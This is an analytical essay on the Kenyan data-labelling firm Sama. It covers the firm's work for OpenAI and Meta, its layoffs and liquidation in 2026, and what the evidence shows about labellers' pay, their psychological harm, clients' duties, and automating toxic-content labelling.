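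Workers opposed to the change, cited by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, say President William Ruto announced in December 2024 that he would change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024 could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour and human rights violations. Thirty-five technology workers went to court to stop the bill, arguing that the Senate had held no public hearings and had favoured the companies. They also said the majority leader had confirmed that technology firms had threatened to withdraw their investments unless the bill passed. Parliament was still considering it when Fairwork published its second assessment in late 2025.

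### The loss of Meta and the liquidation

Sama kept its labelling work for Meta after it gave up content moderation. In March 2026 the press reported that some Sama workers had seen private footage from Meta's smart glasses, including people using the toilet or having sex. Kenya's data protection regulator confirmed on 31 March that it was investigating, according to HapaKenya (2026).

Meta then ended the contract, saying that Sama "don't meet our standards", according to Booth's *Kenyan firm sacks more than 1,000 workers after losing Meta contract* (2026). Sama attributed the loss to changes in its client's programmes and said it had tried to keep the work. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported that Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi on 16 April. Most of them worked on the Meta contract, according to TechCabal's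 *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*.

If Sama still had a little over 3,000 workers in Kenya, it dismissed about a third of them at once. The OpenAI project had employed between 36 and 51 workers.

Vota, who had himself promoted impact sourcing, argues that its backers never considered what would happen if a large client left. He cites a randomised trial in which the economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar followed 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training. Those who received training and a referral to a job at Sama went on to earn 37% more per month than the comparison group, while those who received only the training had no measurable gain after two and a half years. The benefit seems to have come from access to the job, which makes losing it more serious. People who left Sama during the study also reported higher earnings,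 but they left one at a time, and the labour market never had to absorb 1,108 people with similar skills in the same month.

Seven months later, on 9 November 2026, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama was winding down its operations and selling its assets. His source was a letter to creditors in which the company blamed lawsuits.

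The lawsuits had become a burden. Sama had been in court since 2022, and the newest claim was worth about $28 million at the 2025 exchange rate, seven times the value of its old Facebook moderation contract. But no court is known to have ordered it to pay damages on that scale, and it had survived four years of litigation while Meta was still a client. Losing the Meta contract probably contributed at least as much to its liquidation. A company writing to its creditors also has reason to emphasise claims it disputes rather than a client's complaint about its standards. Sama's accounts might show how much each contributed, but they are not public.

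The lawsuits and the lost contract both arose from Sama's work for Meta, and Sama had ended its work for OpenAI long before TIME published its report on the labellers. The report may have damaged Sama's reputation, but it did not cause the company's liquidation.

The liquidation makes Meta's liability more important to the people suing, because if they won an award against Sama, they would have to compete with other creditors for its remaining assets. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan group that supports technology workers, responded with a public statement calling for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing, so that workers would not have to pursue a contractor while its client avoided responsibility.

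## What the report is used to argue

Perrigo's article became very well known, although the project it described was small. CJR credited it with energising the debate about how AI companies treat their workers. Writers have since used it to support claims about pay, psychological harm, clients' duties and RLHF, and to argue for automating the work.

### Whether the pay was exploitative

Critics call the pay exploitative because agents earned very little, had few alternatives and worked for a client that could easily have afforded more. Perrigo wrote that they took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour, while the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. He also noted that OpenAI was reportedly in talks with investors at a valuation of $29 billion.

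The comparison with receptionists is misleading. At the exchange rate Perrigo used for the agents' salary, the receptionists' minimum of $1.52 is the 188.30 shillings an hour listed in Grant Thornton's *Wage Guide 2018* (2019). That rate is before tax, includes a housing allowance and applies to someone hired by the hour. The agents' wage is after tax, and Sama paid them by the month. A receptionist on a monthly contract had a minimum of 20,904.90 shillings a month. Under *The Regulation of Wages (General) Order, 1982*, as Kenya Law publishes it, an employer who provides no housing must add 15%, for a total of about 24,000 shillings. Kenya did not raise these rates until May 2022, after the OpenAI work had ended.

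| Monthly amount | Kenyan shillings |
|---|---|
| Receptionist's minimum in Nairobi, without housing allowance | 20,905 |
| Agent's basic salary | 21,000 |
| Receptionist's minimum with housing allowance | about 24,000 |
| Sama's own estimate of a living wage for 2022 | 27,469 |
| Agent's basic salary and bonus for explicit material | about 29,600 |
| Average earnings in formal employment, 2021 | about 68,900 |

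An agent's basic salary was 95 shillings above the lower of the two minimums. That minimum also applies to general clerks, so Sama may well have used it to set the salary. If the salary was also supposed to cover housing, it was about 3,000 shillings less than a receptionist was entitled to, though the bonus more than made up the difference. Kenya had no specific minimum for data labellers, so the comparison doesn't show that Sama broke the law.

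Sama's own estimate of a living wage is more damaging to the company. Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023), who interviewed 46 Sama workers and managers during Fairwork's first assessment, report it in *The poverty of ethical AI*. Sama calculated that the living wage had risen by 14.3% in 2022, which implies about 24,000 shillings the year before. An agent's basic salary was below the living wage in both years. By Sama's estimate, agents on the OpenAI project could count on a living wage only because they received a bonus for reading explicit material.

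Agents also earned much less than most Kenyans in formal jobs. The average in the table comes from the Kenyan statistics bureau's *Economic Survey 2023*. According to Nation.Africa's *42pc of formal sector workers earn below Sh50,000*, about 10% of the country's 2.9 million formal employees earned less than 30,000 shillings a month in 2021. Even with the bonus, an agent was in that bottom tenth. But these figures leave out pay from informal jobs, which made up 16 million of the 19.1 million jobs outside small-scale farming and herding in 2022. For many of the people Sama recruited, informal work or unemployment was a more realistic alternative than a formal job at average pay.

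Defenders of such jobs can point to the randomised trial that Vota cites, *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021). The 37% rise in earnings is an average for everyone referred for a job, but only about half of them ever worked at Sama, so the gain for those who did was probably about twice as large. Women who were referred earned 60% more than women in the comparison group, and men who were referred earned 26% more than men in that group. Most of the overall rise came from having more work, since the referred group worked 22% more hours and its earnings per hour rose by only about 12%.

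The trial ran from 2017 to 2020, when Sama's staff were doing jobs such as tagging images for clients like Google and Walmart, so it can't show whether a job reading accounts of sexual abuse left people better off. It also compares a job at Sama with whatever else applicants could find, which doesn't settle whether the pay was fair. For example, a driver who charges a stranded motorist $1,000 for a lift leaves him better off but still takes unfair advantage of him.

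Muldoon and colleagues similarly argue that competition holds down pay in impact sourcing, even at a company with a social mission, unless workers, clients or regulators push back. They accept that Sama was among the better employers in its industry, and one senior manager told them it paid 10% to 15% above the market rate. But clients can move labelling work between countries to save small amounts, so a supplier that raises wages risks losing contracts.

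That pressure can't explain why pay on the OpenAI project had to be so low. Doubling a wage of $1.44 an hour for all of the roughly 12,000 hours OpenAI paid for would have cost about $17,000 more, plus tax, on contracts worth about $150,000. The agents' pay was probably fair if fair pay only has to beat a worker's alternatives, but by the employer's own calculation it was unfair if fair pay has to cover a decent living without a bonus for reading about abuse.

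### Evidence of psychological harm

Perrigo's four interviews are good evidence that the work distressed some labellers, but they don't show how many. Nobody published an assessment of the workers' mental health from before the project, so the effect of the text is also hard to separate from the effects of other strains in their lives.

The best evidence of severe harm comes from moderators of images and video, not from people who only read. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) notes that moderators who view streams of traumatic material have reported anxiety, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress, including intrusive memories. Some data labellers in Kenya also work with such images. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of the Data Labelers Association, a Nairobi labour group, told AFP (2025)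 that labellers had to "zoom into the wounds of dead people" to outline them for an AI system, without mental health support.

This research is difficult to apply to OpenAI's labellers. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, a 2025 study, describes a job in which people may see graphic images, videos and text, often have 10 to 30 seconds to decide on each item, and may make thousands of decisions in a shift. The labellers handled far fewer items but spent much longer on each. Nobody has established whether this is more or less harmful than a quick look at a picture. Some protections for moderators also don't work for labellers. For example, a company can alter an image to make it less upsetting, but a labeller still has to read the words.

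The 2025 study cites closer evidence from another profession, a systematic review that found a high prevalence of secondary trauma (trauma from exposure to other people's suffering) among legal professionals with traumatised clients. Lawyers learn about much of that suffering from testimony and documents, so written accounts could plausibly harm people too. Unlike the labellers, though, lawyers also meet the victims.

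The newest Kenyan figures measure exhaustion rather than trauma. Six in ten respondents called their work mentally exhausting in WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), a survey conducted with the Data Labelers Association. Only 57 people completed the voluntary survey, which took place during the layoffs that followed Meta's departure from Sama. It covered data work in general, so it can't show how reading toxic text affects people.

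A proper test of harm would follow the same workers over time. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* did this for 18 months with moderators in a resilience programme. No one has published anything similar for OpenAI's teams. The work probably harmed some of the workers, and later accounts by named workers make this more likely, but there is no sound basis for a percentage.

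### OpenAI's responsibility for conditions at Sama

OpenAI told TIME that it bought the labels and that Sama was responsible for managing the workers' pay and mental health. OpenAI belonged to the Partnership on AI, a coalition of AI organisations that published guidance on buying this kind of work in 2021, the year OpenAI signed the contracts. Muldoon and colleagues summarise the guidance in five points, which OpenAI's known conduct only partly matches.

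| What the guidance asks of AI companies | What is known about OpenAI and Sama |
|---|---|
| Choose suppliers ethically | OpenAI said it chose Sama partly for its commitment to good practices |
| Design and assign tasks with workers' interests in mind | OpenAI supplied the text and believed that Sama limited exposure to it |
| Set appropriate prices and payment terms | OpenAI agreed an hourly price with Sama and left wages to the company |
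| Carry out quality assurance | Sama's quality analysts checked the agents' labels |
| Communicate directly with workers | Labellers could ask OpenAI's researchers about labels, but no published evidence shows that they could complain to them about conditions |

OpenAI has a reasonable defence. Sama legally employed the workers, knew the local labour market and advertised itself as ethical. OpenAI was also a small client that could not supervise every manager in Nairobi. If a manager refused someone individual counselling, as one worker alleged, Sama bears most of the blame.

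The defence is weaker for matters that OpenAI controlled. It chose the material and agreed the price, and it could have required limits on exposure in the contract. It could also have asked to see payslips. *Thinking Upstream* (2023) discusses a proposal that software buyers routinely ask whether labellers were paid an appropriate wage, as buyers of physical goods often do. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it hadn't known how little of its fee reached the workers, which suggests it never asked.

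Muldoon and colleagues found that some of the better conditions at Sama existed because clients had asked for them. They also found that managers enforced strict discipline because they believed clients would demand speed and quality. So OpenAI's statement that it set no productivity targets is only a partial answer, because a supplier may set harsh targets to keep a client who never asked for them.

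Companies face no penalty for ignoring voluntary guidance. Muldoon and colleagues point to Germany's Supply Chain Act, which requires companies to look for human rights risks among their suppliers, with fines of up to €8 million for violations. The Act took effect in January 2023, after Sama's work for OpenAI had ended.

Stricter duties could also encourage clients to leave. Meta cited its standards when it dropped Sama. If a client's responsibility ended with the contract, leaving would be the cheapest way to avoid these duties. A useful rule would have to cover notice, severance pay and the continued counselling that OpenAI's former labellers said they didn't get.

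### The report as evidence about RLHF

Sama's Kenyan workers sorted passages for a toxicity filter, but writers on RLHF often present them as the hidden workforce behind RLHF. These writers reason that RLHF made ChatGPT usable, that it depends on human ratings, and that TIME's report shows how AI companies treat the people who supply those ratings. The last step fails because the report describes people doing different work.

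Academic writing also mixes up the groups of workers. In their introduction, Muldoon and colleagues describe Sama workers who earned less than $2 an hour on content moderation contracts and suffered reprisals for trying to form a union. That description fits the Facebook moderators but not OpenAI's labellers.

In a 2023 survey of RLHF's limitations, Stephen Casper and colleagues listed the difficulty of finding representative evaluators and getting good feedback from them. The Sama project offers little evidence on either problem, because nobody there is known to have rated a model's answers. Researchers can't use it to show, for example, that tired or distressed raters distorted ChatGPT's behaviour.

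TIME's report supports the broader claim that OpenAI relied on low-paid workers, through a contractor it did not name, to make ChatGPT fit for the public. OpenAI used both labelling and ranking in the same product, but the Kenyan labellers' pay and distress are not evidence about the people who ranked answers, such as the InstructGPT contractors.

Other work on language models can also be distressing. Red-teamers try to make a model produce harmful output so that its developer can fix the problem. *When Testing AI Tests Us* explains that they have to invent ways around the model's safeguards, document the disturbing results and start again. The paper uses research on content moderators, including a survey of 188 of them, to explain the risks. Red-teaming is more relevant than the Sama project to concerns that making chatbots safer may harm workers. But some red-teamers work directly for companies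 such as Meta, so their pay and job security may be very different from those of Sama's agents.

Kenyans now work on language models too. Edwin Mwaura, a labeller with eight years' experience, told WageIndicator that his work had included prompting the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. His account alone can't show how many people do this work or what they are paid.

### Whether AI can take over the work

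If reading toxic text harms the people who label it, a model could label it instead. Anthropic moved towards this in December 2022 with Constitutional AI. Its researchers wrote a short list of principles and had a model criticise and revise its own answers according to them. A model then judged which of two answers followed the principles better. These judgements replaced human ratings of harmlessness, though people still rated answers for helpfulness.

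OpenAI applied a similar idea to moderation in August 2023. Its policy experts labelled a small set of examples, compared their labels with GPT-4's, clarified the policy where they differed, and repeated the process. GPT-4 could then label large amounts of text to train a smaller filter. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 labelled text about as well as lightly trained moderators but worse than experienced ones. OpenAI said the method could relieve the mental burden on human moderators.

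Models have improved greatly since then, so there is now a strong technical case for automating most of what Sama's agents did. But people still have to write the policy, settle disputed cases and check the model's labels. Companies may also keep hiring people because they are cheap, or because a project involves material that the companies' models handle badly.

People in Kenya still label data. In June 2026, WageIndicator described workers at outsourcing firms tagging photos, reviewing text and annotating video. *'A.I. Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes Michael Geoffrey Asia, who spent eight hours at a stretch watching pornography and annotating what happened in every frame. The Data Labelers Association grew from about 800 members in October 2025 to 1,100 by June 2026, though this may show only that more workers are organising, not that there is more work. None of this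 shows that a leading AI company still pays people to sort abusive text as OpenAI did in 2021.

Pay for data work remains low. In the month before WageIndicator's survey, women earned an average of about 21,800 shillings from their main platform or employer, and men about 26,100. Both averages are below the 27,797 shillings that Grant Thornton (2026) lists as the monthly minimum wage for a Nairobi receptionist, although respondents worked different hours and some had several jobs. After adjusting for hours, WageIndicator found that most respondents earned at least the minimum wage for similar work. Only two in ten men, and none of the women, earned enough to cover their living and work costs.

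Employment is also insecure. A former moderator told AlgorithmWatch (2026) that her employer, a large American outsourcing firm, had repeatedly put her "on the bench" for months, leaving her without a stable income. In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), the association's president, Joan Kinyua, says that labellers who were not paid for a full month's work had nobody to report it to. She also says that discussions of platform workers usually cover drivers and couriers but leave out labellers.

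Automation would reduce the number of people who have to read toxic text, but it could make the remaining jobs worse. When a model handles the easy passages, people are left with the ones it can't classify and a sample of those it has flagged. This selection makes more of what they read disturbing, as it did in OpenAI's own filter research. The remaining labellers would need shorter shifts and better care than Sama's workers described having.

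Workers replaced by AI would no longer be exposed to the material, but they would also lose their income. Sama's labellers raised this objection when the company cancelled the OpenAI project, and Mwaura has the same worry. He told WageIndicator that employers outside the industry don't value his experience, and that he didn't know whether he would still have a job in a month or two.
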